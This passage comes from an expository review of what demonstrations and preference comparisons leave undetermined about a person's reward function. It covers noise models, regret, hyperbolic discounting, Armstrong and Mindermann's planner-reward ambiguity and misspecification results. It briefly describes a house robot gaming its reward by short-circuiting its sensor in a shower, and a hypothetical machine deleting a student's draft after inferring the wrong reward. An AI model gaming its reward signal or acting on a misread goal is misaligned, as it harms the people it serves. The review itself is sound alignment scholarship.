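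*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) also allows a continuum of actions, in tasks with a fixed number of steps. Demonstrations then determine the reward except for shaping and changes on sets of steps that have probability zero, such as a different reward at one exact point on a road.

The fast rates in the paper's title apply to rewards that are weighted sums of known features. With n demonstrations, the squared error in the estimated weights falls in proportion to 1/n. But this error measure excludes any combination of weights that amounts to shaping, so the error can approach zero while those combinations remain completely unknown. The set of excluded combinations does not depend on the true weights, so a designer who knows the environment could list them before collecting any demonstrations.

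### Mistakes that show strength of preference

It may seem odd that noisy comparisons of fragments leave less open than noiseless ones. Offer someone with the original two-state reward a choice between one step of staying in X and a fragment with no steps, which is worth 0. With β = 1 they choose the step 73% of the time. If the step is staying in Y, they choose it 88% of the time. When p is the probability of choosing the step, the learner can recover the reward directly:

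R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) ln[p / (1 − p)].

A person who never made mistakes would choose both steps every time. The learner would find out that both rewards are positive and, by comparing the steps, that staying in Y has the larger reward, but it might never find out how much larger.

Noiseless comparisons determine the ratio between rewards when fragments of different lengths tie. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a single state with two actions, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 1 + γ. One step of the better action has the same discounted return as two steps of the other, and this tie holds only if both rewards are scaled together. In a task without such ties, the ratio can remain undetermined.

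Ranking outcomes can leave the best action undetermined, because that action may depend on how much better one outcome is than another. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) describe a choice between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a risky one that wins or loses with equal probability. Losing has a reward of -10. The risky action is better if winning has a reward of 11, and the safe action is better if winning has a reward of 9. Someone who compares the three outcomes without error ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the comparisons never show which action is better.

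With Boltzmann noise and β = 1, the frequency of mistakes would in principle determine the reward for winning. A person would choose safety over winning about once in 8,100 comparisons if that reward were 9, and about once in 60,000 if it were 11. No realistic study could measure such rare mistakes, and even if one did, the inference would depend on the noise having exactly the Boltzmann form. Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise do not provide this information.

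Choices between lotteries can reveal the relative sizes of rewards even if the person makes no mistakes. For example, a person might choose between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble that wins with probability q and otherwise loses 10. If winning pays 11, the person prefers the gamble when q exceeds 10/21, or about 48%. If winning pays 9, q must exceed 10/19, or about 53%. By varying q, a learner can find the ratio between the two rewards but not their scale, because doubling every reward changes none of these choices. This is the classical result of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which Skalse and colleagues translate into rewards for single steps.

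Noisy choices reveal the scale of the rewards only if the learner knows the noise level. A person with β = 1 and two-state rewards of 1, 0, 2 and 0 behaves exactly like a person with β = 0.5 and rewards of 2, 0, 4 and 0, so the learner can't tell weak preferences with reliable choices from strong preferences with careless ones. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, lists this ambiguity among the limits of inferring rewards from behaviour.

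If a learner does not know β, positive scaling is therefore an additional ambiguity in every row of the table that involves noise. Not knowing the scale does not change what is best for one person, but it prevents the learner from weighing that person's reward against someone else's. If the learner is also unsure what kind of mistakes people make, much more than the scale may be undetermined.

### Judging decisions instead of rewards

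The results for comparisons so far assume that people judge a fragment by the rewards it contains. Knox and colleagues doubt this. They describe two clips of a car moving at high speed near a brick wall. In one, the car is about to crash. In the other, it escapes with only a scrape. The first clip contains more reward because only the second includes a penalty, but Knox and colleagues expect most people to prefer the second.

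They propose that people judge fragments by regret, the total amount by which the decisions in a fragment fall short of the best ones:

regret(ζ) = Σ [V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)],

where the sum runs over the steps of the fragment ζ. The person prefers ζ₁ to ζ₂ with probability σ(regret(ζ₂) − regret(ζ₁)), where σ is again the logistic function.

The two models can predict opposite preferences even in a simple comparison. In the two-state task, staying in X for one step gives a reward of 1 and moving gives 0, so someone who judges by reward prefers staying 73% of the time. But staying has a regret of 0.8 and moving has none, so someone who judges by regret prefers moving 69% of the time. A learner that assumes the wrong model would therefore tend to get the order of the two options wrong, whether it is inferring their rewards or their regrets.

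Knox and colleagues asked people recruited online to compare fragments of a delivery task on a grid. The regret model predicted their preferences better, and the rewards learned with it led to better policies. But the model assumes that people recognise good decisions when they see them, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this will hold less well where people have little expertise.

They also prove that the reward is identifiable from regret-based comparisons, even without noise. The best possible regret is zero, so the highest-ranked fragments are exactly those that contain only optimal decisions, and together these show which actions are optimal in every state. Here "identifiable" means only that the learner can find a reward with the same optimal policies as the person's own, which is a weaker sense than Skalse and colleagues use. Regret is the negative of a sum of advantages, and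 neither shaping nor redistribution changes any advantage. Regret-based comparisons therefore leave at least as much about the reward undetermined as watching a Boltzmann-rational person does.

Knox and colleagues also prove that comparisons based on summed rewards can fail to identify even the optimal policies. In the table, noisy comparisons of fragments leave open only the rewards of impossible transitions. The two results are compatible because they assume different sets of comparisons. Knox and colleagues assume that people compare fragments of equal length, as is common in practice. Without discounting, adding a constant to every reward then raises both sums equally and changes no comparison. Skalse and colleagues also allow comparisons with an empty fragment, which would reveal the constant.

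Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy if all trajectories are equally long. Otherwise, it can reverse the purpose of a task. Suppose each step gives a reward of -1 until the person reaches a goal, so the best policy is to get there quickly. If we add 2 to every reward, each step gives a reward of 1, and the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. In grid tasks that end at a goal, Knox and colleagues found that learning from summed rewards performed catastrophically unless they added a correction for this problem.

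The table assumes that the learner knows the discount factor γ, but reward-based comparisons of single steps contain no information about it. The learner could find out from such comparisons that staying in Y gives more reward than staying in X and still not know whether to leave X, because leaving is better only if γ is above 0.5.

### Two answers to one prompt

Knox and colleagues point out that the training of language models, the best-known application of comparisons, treats each answer as a single step. A person reads a prompt x and chooses between two answers, y₁ and y₂. Under the usual logistic model, the probability of each choice depends only on the difference r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), so adding a number c(x) to the reward of every answer to prompt x does not change the probabilities. The comparisons therefore leave one constant undetermined for each prompt.

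Suppose two answers about cooking pasta have rewards of 3 and 1, and two answers about chest pain have rewards of 2 and 0. People prefer the better answer 88% of the time in both cases, and would do the same if the chest pain answers had rewards of −6 and −8. The comparisons show which chest pain answer is better and by how much, but not whether either is good.

The free constants are a case of potential shaping. The task ends after the answer, and the potential there is zero, so shaping subtracts Φ(x) from the reward of every answer to x. In the table, noisy comparisons of whole trajectories require all starting states to have the same potential, because people compare trajectories with different starting states. When people compare only answers to the same prompt, each prompt can have a different potential.

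The constant does not affect the choice between answers to a given prompt. It matters if a company uses the learned reward as an absolute grade, for example to decide whether an answer is good enough to show or to find topics a model handles badly. Part of the grade then depends on where training happened to set the constants. Asking people whether they would prefer an answer to none would supply the missing zero point, just as the empty fragment does.

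### People who discount hyperbolically

All of these results use exponential discounting, in which each step of delay reduces a reward by the same factor. Behavioural research suggests that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt). In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) work out what the behaviour of hyperbolic discounters leaves undetermined about their reward functions.

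They use a gym example with k = 1. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits afterwards 30, and going home 0. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. On arrival at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. A naive person doesn't foresee this change of mind, so they join and then go home. A sophisticated person foresees it and never joins. A resolute person joins and exercises as planned.

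Skalse and Abate prove that, in tasks that end within a fixed number of steps, the behaviour of noisy versions of the naive and the sophisticated person determines the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping. Like ordinary potential shaping, the modified form lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, but it no longer guarantees that all the rewards in a class have the same optimal policies.

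The gym example shows how this can happen. A second naive person could have a reward of 1 for joining, −1 for exercising and 0 for the benefits. She values joining at 1 and exercising at −1, as the first person does. With β = 1, both join 73% of the time and, once at the gym, exercise 27% of the time. They behave the same way even though the first wants to be fit but gives in to temptation, while the second likes having a membership and dislikes exercise.

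An adviser who discounts exponentially, with γ = 0.9, should tell the first person to exercise, because exercise is then worth −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11, and should tell the second to go home. However long the learner watches, it can't tell which advice to give, even though it knows exactly how both people discount. Skalse and Abate prove that nearly every task of this kind has the same problem. Unless a delay of one step reduces rewards by the same factor for the person and the adviser, for every reward there is another that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies.

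### Imperfect demonstrators and opponents

Demonstrations often come from several people with different levels of skill. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) handles this without a model of noise. It gives each demonstrator a declared limit, ε, on how far their behaviour falls short of the best possible. The learner keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits.

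More demonstrators can only shrink this set. A new demonstrator is certain to shrink it if ε < α/N, where N is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators have visited and α is the discounted share of time that the new one spends on pairs they haven't visited. If they have visited 100 pairs and the share is 10%, ε must be below 0.001, on a scale where all the rewards add up to one. This condition is demanding, but the set can shrink even when it isn't met.

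Kim and colleagues also prove that demonstrators who are all far from optimal can narrow the set of possible rewards almost as far as an optimal demonstrator would, if their demonstrations together have enough coverage. Many rewards still remain, including one that gives everything the same value, so the learner needs another rule to avoid choosing that one.

Opponents add another kind of ambiguity, because their behaviour depends on what they expect others to do. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds, as when poachers respond to ranger patrols. The follower takes action b with probability proportional to

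exp(η Σ μ(a) r(a, b)),

where μ(a) is the probability of the leader's action a, r is the follower's reward and η plays the part of β. A leader who never changes policy can learn only the follower's average reward for each action, and only up to a constant. This resembles redistribution, with the leader's action in place of the successor state.

Suppose rangers toss a coin each day to choose which of two valleys to patrol. One poacher gains 4 in an unguarded valley and loses 4 in a guarded one. Another gets 0 either way. Both poachers average 0 in each valley, so both split their days evenly between the two. If the rangers moved permanently to the northern valley, the first poacher, with η = 1, would go south on 99.97% of days, while the second would still split his days evenly.

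Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no amount of data from a single fixed policy can guarantee the leader a better than even chance of a near-optimal result. Rangers who varied their patrols could tell the two poachers apart, because each new patrol pattern averages the poacher's rewards differently.

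## Why unknown irrationality makes the reward unrecoverable without assumptions

Potential shaping leaves the reward ambiguous even to a learner that knows exactly how a person turns rewards into choices. Real learners don't know this. People procrastinate, misjudge risks and follow satellite navigation without thinking, so a learner has to work out both what they want and how well they pursue it.

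Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a learner can find out about a person if it assumes nothing about how rational that person is. They describe the person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and the planner p is the process that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's skill, false beliefs and biases. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R).

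In this setup, the learner knows the person's complete policy, which makes its task as easy as possible. It can predict what the person would do in every state, so watching for longer would add nothing. The policy π is deterministic, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. A pair consisting of a planner p and a reward function R is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π, and the learner has to choose among the compatible pairs.

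### Any reward fits any behaviour

For any policy π and any reward R, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives. Then p(R) = π, so R is compatible with the policy. This works for every R, so the behaviour rules out no reward. A driver who takes the lane every evening might hate jams, love them, or care only about something unrelated to driving.

In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of a reward is

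P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over planners. A learner can't compute it without P(p), a prior over planners. Assuming that people are Boltzmann-rational with a known β amounts to putting all of that prior on one planner. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

A machine that has no idea what the person wants might still look for a policy that does fairly well under every possible reward. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, had already shown how badly this can go in a related problem, where the reward signals a machine receives may be wrong in any way. In one example, a house robot gets the maximum reading by standing in the shower, where water short-circuits its sensor. If any error is possible,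 the robot can't tell whether the false reading is the one from the shower or the one from baking cakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply the theorem to human behaviour, which they treat as a corrupted version of the best policy. A policy's regret is how far its expected return falls short of the best possible. Suppose that under R the best and worst policies have returns M and m, and the machine's policy has return V. The machine's regret is then M − V. Under −R every return changes sign, so the best possible return is −m, the machine gets −V, and its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so one of them must be at least half of that. For the R with the largest gap between M and m, that gap is the greatest regret any policy could have under any reward. Every policy therefore has a worst-case regret of at least half the maximum.

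*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a similar theorem. In its example, a machine moves between two states, only one of which is rewarding. If the machine doesn't know which state that is, it can do no better in the worst case than alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable reward.

The bound concerns the worst case. A learner with good reason to think R is far more likely than −R could do much better on average, but that reason would have to come from something other than behaviour.

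### Five explanations of one driver

Scientists usually prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the same data, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this principle doesn't rule out explanations that seem contrived, such as a planner that ignores its reward, because those explanations are also very simple. They construct three, which they call degenerate, and add a fourth that reverses the sensible explanation. The table applies them to a driver who always takes the lane.

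| Pair | Planner | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Usually finds a good route | 10 for arriving home, −10 per step in a jam |
| Indifferent | Takes the lane whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the driver does in each state, 0 for anything else |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the driver does in each state, 0 for anything else |
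| Negated | Usually finds a bad route | −10 for arriving home, 10 per step in a jam |

(Dividing all the rewards by 10 would bring them into the range between −1 and 1.)

The negated planner −p maps each reward R to the policy that p would produce for −R, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). Applying −p to −R therefore gives p(R), the original policy.

A machine that adopted the indifferent pair would have no reason to do anything for the driver. If it adopted the greedy pair, it would copy her exactly, including her mistakes, because under that pair everything she does is what she wants. If it adopted the negated pair, it would look for traffic jams.

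Opposite rewards can also fit someone who plans well, so ruling out planners that seek the worst result doesn't remove the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one unlikely hand would beat hers, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better cards. In this hand the two rewards are exact negatives, and each explanation makes her choice rational given her beliefs about Bob's cards. Those beliefs are part of the planner.

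### Why simplicity doesn't separate a reward from its negative

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program, in a chosen programming language, that outputs a description of it.

The argument uses six basic operations. A program can run a planner on a reward to get a policy. It can turn a policy into a planner that ignores its input, or into a reward function that gives 1 for following the policy. It can pair a planner with a zero reward, pair a reward with the greedy planner, or reverse the signs of a planner and reward together. Most programming languages can express each operation in a line or two.

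Chains of these operations turn any compatible pair into each of the others. To build the indifferent pair, a program runs the planner, turns the resulting policy into a planner that ignores its input, and attaches a zero reward. To build the greedy pair, it turns the policy into a reward and attaches the greedy planner. Reversing the signs of the greedy pair gives the anti-greedy pair, and reversing the signs of the original pair gives the negated one. A language is c-reasonable if none of these four constructions adds more than c bits to the complexity of any pair.

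Each degenerate pair can be built from the simplest pair compatible with the policy by adding at most c bits of complexity. Reversing the signs of a pair also adds at most c bits, and doing so twice restores the original, so the original and negated pairs are within c bits of each other.

A common way to express a preference for simplicity is a prior that halves with each additional bit, so that P(p, R) is proportional to 2^(−K(p, R)). The two pairs predict the same behaviour, so no data can shift the odds between them. This gives

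2^(−c) ≤ P(p, R | data) / P(−p, −R | data) ≤ 2^c.

The same limits apply to the rewards themselves. Every compatible pair that contains R has a partner that contains −R, and the probabilities of the partners differ by a factor of at most 2^c. Adding up the probabilities on each side gives

2^(−c) ≤ P(R | data) / P(−R | data) ≤ 2^c.

The learner's odds between a reward and its negative can never exceed 8 to 1 when c = 3, or 1,024 to 1 when c = 10. A learner that knew the driver was Boltzmann-rational would face no such limit, because the driver would behave differently under the opposite reward.

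How much this matters depends on c. If c were 100, the limit would be about 10^30 to 1, which would allow near certainty. But that certainty would come entirely from the prior, and nothing in the argument shows that the prior would favour the right reward. The actual gap may also be much smaller than c. For example, a programmer can sometimes reverse a planner by replacing "max" with "min", which leaves the program the same length.

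### Is the sensible explanation more complex?

Simplicity can't rule out the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that it even counts against the sensible pair, which would be much more complex than the simplest one. They call this a conjecture and support it mostly with qualitative arguments, since formally defining "sensible" would already solve most of the problem.

A standard result about Kolmogorov complexity makes the conjecture more precise. Any compatible pair is enough to compute the policy, so the pair's complexity equals, up to a small constant, the policy's complexity plus the length of the extra instructions needed to get from the policy's shortest program to the pair. The degenerate pairs need very few extra instructions, so the conjecture is true if the sensible pair needs many.

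One of their arguments is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to specify the strength of such effects for every person and product. But the policy already contains those details, because they affect what people buy. So the argument shows that the sensible pair is complex, but not that it needs many instructions beyond the policy.

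Armstrong and Mindermann have better evidence that comes from disagreement about what counts as rational. Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People also disagree about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds when researchers argued for one answer. If people who see the same behaviour divide it differently into wants and mistakes, their judgements must depend on something besides the behaviour. It is hard to say how much extra information this requires, because picking one of a thousand rival explanations takes only ten bits, while a thousand independent yes-or-no judgements would take a thousand.

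They also point out that nobody has found a simple method for deriving the sensible pair, despite centuries of work on human rationality. This is only weak evidence that no such method exists. Physicists haven't found all the laws of nature either, yet they still expect simplicity to guide them. Physics has degenerate explanations too, such as a "law" that lists everything that ever happens. The shortest program for a person's behaviour may be organised into goals and a way of pursuing them, in which case the sensible pair would be easy to read off.

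If so, the conjecture would be false, but the negated pair would still be within c bits of the sensible one, so the limit on the odds between a reward and its negative doesn't depend on the conjecture.

How simple a pair is depends on the language used to describe it. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair needs a very long program. Simplicity would then favour the right answer, but only because the designer had built that answer into the language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable, so they assume that c is small instead of proving it. The assumption seems safe for ordinary programming languages because the operations are so short.

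Counting running time as well as length doesn't help much. The greedy pair looks slow because its planner runs the whole policy again for each action it compares, but a planner that detects this kind of reward could run the policy once and copy its output. The indifferent pair doesn't need this shortcut. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This would exclude all three degenerate pairs but still allow mixtures that use the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest.

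### Evidence from brains and speech

Besides behaviour, the algorithm a person uses to make decisions is evidence about what they want. If we could read Alice's, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is high. Then she presumably wants the money. A different algorithm could produce the same action in this hand by estimating her chance from Bob's manner and calling when the chance is low. In that case, she presumably wants him to win.

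This inference relies on knowing what the variables in the algorithm represent. Armstrong and Mindermann give them names, such as one for Alice's cards and one for Bob's behaviour, but neurons have no such labels. In an online discussion with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes guessed that even a complete and perfect model of the human brain would not help unless we also had a function that took a snapshot of the model and returned the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. Brain data could rule out many planners that compute behaviour in the wrong way, but someone would still have to decide which of the remaining processes count as wanting something and which as making a mistake.

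Speech raises a similar problem, because the driver's answer to a question about jams is part of her policy, and the planner produces it just as it produces her driving. Under the sensible pair, "I hate jams" is a true report, while under the negated pair it is one more thing she does to get the worst result. To learn from her answer, a machine has to assume that people's statements about their wishes are usually true. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's reports of their own values can change with something as trivial as question order, so the machine would also need to know which reports to trust.

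### Normative assumptions

People constantly infer what others want, and they often agree about it. Since the same theorem applies to people, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The assumptions may be hard to write down even though people use them with little effort, just as recognising a face is easy for people but took engineers decades to program.

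Some of these assumptions are short. One is that people get more of what they want than they would by acting at random. If the driver's policy does better than random driving under R, it does worse under −R, so the assumption rules out −R. It likewise rules out one of every reward and its negative, except where the two policies tie. The negated pair is therefore much easier to exclude than the simplicity argument alone suggests. But about half of all rewards remain, including the one that rewards the driver for doing exactly what she does. Excluding that one requires an assumption about which actions are mistakes.

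Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that such an assumption is the central difficulty. In what he called the easy goal inference problem, we have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and we have to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano still considers this version wide open, even though it removes every practical obstacle.

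Machine learning researchers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate. A perfectly accurate model of the driver would predict every evening when she follows her satellite navigation into a jam, and a car that copied the model would take her into the same jams. To do better than she does, the car needs information about which parts of her behaviour not to copy. In inverse reinforcement learning, this information comes from the model of her errors, which Christiano calls "the main affair". We can't check that model against data the way we check a prediction.

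Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow tasks such as driving, where people are nearly rational, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. He also warns against looking for whatever the brain is optimised to achieve, because the most likely answer is reproductive success, and few people would want a machine to pursue that for them. Progress in cognitive science might settle the question, but Christiano thinks it more likely to show that the question was badly defined. In that case, the machine's remaining uncertainty would not be about a hidden fact that more study could reveal.

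### Learning the planner from data

The impossibility result applies to a learner with no assumptions, so researchers have tried to find out how few assumptions are enough. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network as the planner, which takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy. Once the network is trained, they can infer a demonstrator's reward by adjusting the reward input until the output matches the demonstrator's behaviour.

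They tested this on simulated demonstrators in random 14-by-14 grids, where seven squares carried a reward or a penalty and moves sometimes went in the wrong direction. The six types of demonstrator were an optimal one, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic one that planned only a few steps ahead, and one overconfident and one underconfident about where a move would take it. Each type also had a version with Boltzmann noise, for a total of twelve demonstrators.

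Both learning methods assume that a demonstrator plans the same way on every grid. One also receives the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations, learns the planner from those, and then infers the rewards for the remaining 1,000. The other receives no true rewards and assumes instead that demonstrators are close to optimal, so it first trains the network on simulated optimal behaviour and then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

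Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning optimally for the inferred reward and measuring how much true reward the plan earned, as a percentage of the maximum. For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational planner, then kept it fixed. The last column replaces the network with a nearly exact calculation of optimal behaviour.

| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Learn from known rewards | Learn without rewards | Exact calculation |
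|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Optimal with noise | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Naive with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |

On average, learning the planner did better than assuming one. But Shah and colleagues found this benefit small compared with the performance lost by using a neural network, since the exact calculation scored 98.1% for an optimal demonstrator and the learned planners scored less than 90%. However, their table shows that the exact calculation did well only when demonstrators made few random mistakes. It scored 8.7% for a noisy but otherwise optimal demonstrator, about 80 points below the learned planners.

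The most informative result comes from a version that received no rewards and skipped the training on optimal behaviour. It had nothing to suggest that the demonstrators were competent, and the rewards it inferred earned 2.6% of the maximum. Yet on new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version that had this training. The network learned to predict what the demonstrators would do but learned almost nothing about what they wanted, which illustrates Christiano's point.

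Both successful methods relied on normative assumptions, either that demonstrators were nearly optimal or that the researchers knew the true rewards for most grids. The researchers knew the rewards in the simulation because they chose them, but someone would have to judge what real people wanted in those 7,000 cases. The assumption that a person plans the same way everywhere is also doubtful, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, because people may have different biases in different kinds of task.

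### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Most designers choose a planner by hand and hope it is close enough. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes too late. A learner that accounts for how often people underestimate such tasks can infer that the student wanted to finish on time. One that attributes the delay to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. A machine acting on that inference might delete the draft so the student could enjoy writing it again.

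Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that small errors in the human model can, in the worst case, cause large errors in the inferred reward. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, they construct a person who differs from the model as little as we like in every state. The observed actions are this person's most likely ones, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. They consider this case unlikely to arise in practice because the construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data.

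They also prove a more hopeful result:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/k) × error in the model.

The error in the model is the average difference between predicted and actual choice probabilities, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The constant k is larger when choice probabilities respond more sharply to changes in the reward. The result requires strong log-concavity, which roughly means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. For example, making chocolate even better won't lead someone who already prefers it to switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates this condition, even though it sounds natural.

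Their experiments support the hopeful result. In one, ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed near-optimal play inferred the wrong location for the pad. As Hong and colleagues moved the learner's model gradually towards the players' actual behaviour, the error shrank, and a small error in the model never caused a large one in the reward. But the learner already knew that the players wanted to land on the pad and had to infer only its location, which excludes most of the alternatives that Armstrong and Mindermann worry about.

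Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, allow any reward function and reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they are exact opposites. If the learner assumes even slightly wrong transition probabilities or a slightly wrong discount factor, the error in the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. A wrong β adds no error on this scale because it only rescales the reward.

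The two-state task from the previous section shows how much a small error in the discount factor can matter. Suppose staying in X has a reward of 101, moving from X to Y 1,000, staying in Y 2, and moving back to X −900. With γ = 0.9, these rewards differ from the original ones only by potential shaping, so a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 still usually leaves X and nearly always stays in Y. With γ = 0.91, the same rewards would make the person almost always stay in X and leave Y. A learner that assumes 0.91 when the truth is 0.9 would therefore treat the person's behaviour as overwhelming evidence against their actual reward.

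These rewards are strange because numbers in the hundreds nearly cancel to produce a preference of 0.8 for leaving X. A prior that favours small rewards would make such cases rare. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards could weaken their results, but point out that the designer would have to be sure the restricted set still included the true reward.

They also prove that, for Boltzmann-rational and entropy-maximising people, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can move the inferred reward almost all the way to its opposite. Such a reversal often matters little. A driver whose lead for the lane is 0.01 takes it on 50.25% of evenings, and one whose lead is −0.01 takes it on 49.75%. Their rewards rank the two routes in opposite orders, but neither driver cares much which one they take, so a machine that confused the drivers would do little harm. The danger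 is greater if β might be very small, because choices this close to even could then come from a strong preference.

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that a single reward fits the data best and for measuring error by the distance between reward parameters. That distance can be tiny even when two rewards rank policies in opposite orders. Both criticisms are fair, but the results don't contradict each other. A learner that already knows nearly everything about the reward can tolerate a rough model of the person, but even a very good model isn't reliable enough if the learner starts by treating every reward as possible.

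Better models of people help in practice. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites Chan and colleagues (2021), who simulated many biases from psychology and found that wrong models could cause large errors, but that these errors shrank as the models improved. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues model people as planning a little way ahead, acting, and then planning again. Their program can infer a goal even from actions that fail to achieve it. A model that assumes optimal behaviour would misread such actions.

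Researchers may also be able to influence how people express preferences, so that their answers fit the model that the learning algorithm assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tests this in studies with people. If this works, it would reduce the error in the model without a better theory of human choice. Researchers would still have to decide which model people should follow, which is itself a normative assumption.

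## How far more environments and other evidence lower the floor

More data of the same kind can't lower the floor on a learner's uncertainty, but a different kind of data, or the same kind from a different situation, sometimes can.

Suppose roadworks raise the chance of a jam on the motorway from 20% to 50%. The lane's lead changes from 0.9v − 0.18j − 0.72 to 0.9v − 0.45j − 0.45. It is now 4.05 for the driver who hates jams, who takes the lane on 98% of evenings, and 1.35 for the one who loves the view, who takes it on 79%. If the driver hates jams, about 18 evenings of roadworks move a learner from even odds to 20 to 1 that they do. A learner that considers every j and v now has one line from ordinary evenings and another from the roadworks. The lines cross at a single point, so the floor on its uncertainty about j falls to zero.

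This learner is given the value of arriving home (10), the value of a clear road (0), and how the driver makes choices. It would learn less from new environments if it started with fewer assumptions.

### Representational and experimental ambiguity

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh study people who act optimally and whose rewards depend only on the state. They call ambiguity representational if no environment could remove it. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change which choices are optimal, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The possibility that the reward is equal in every state also counts as representational ambiguity.

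The rest is experimental ambiguity, between rewards that would lead to different behaviour in some environment the learner hasn't tried. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like square y and pass through it whenever that adds no steps. Moving the walls can distinguish these explanations. If the agent heads for y once x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, it must value y, and the distances show roughly how much.

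An experimenter who could build any environment would need very few of them. To find the best state, the experimenter groups the states in pairs and lets the person either stay in a state or move to its partner. One environment can contain all the pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates. The same method finds the worst state. In every other state, the person then chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, someone who is indifferent at α = 0.3 values the state at 0.7. Each experiment adjusts α for all the states at once and halves the uncertainty about their values. With 100 states, 7 experiments find the best state, 7 find the worst, and 7 more estimate the values of the others to within 0.01.

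For real experimenters, who have a limited choice of environments, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule that picks the environment whose least informative result would rule out the most rewards. They tested it on simulated agents in 10-by-10 mazes where one square had a reward of 10, five had 1, and the rest had none. The learner could change only the walls. The table gives the largest error in any square's inferred reward, averaged over 20 simulations.

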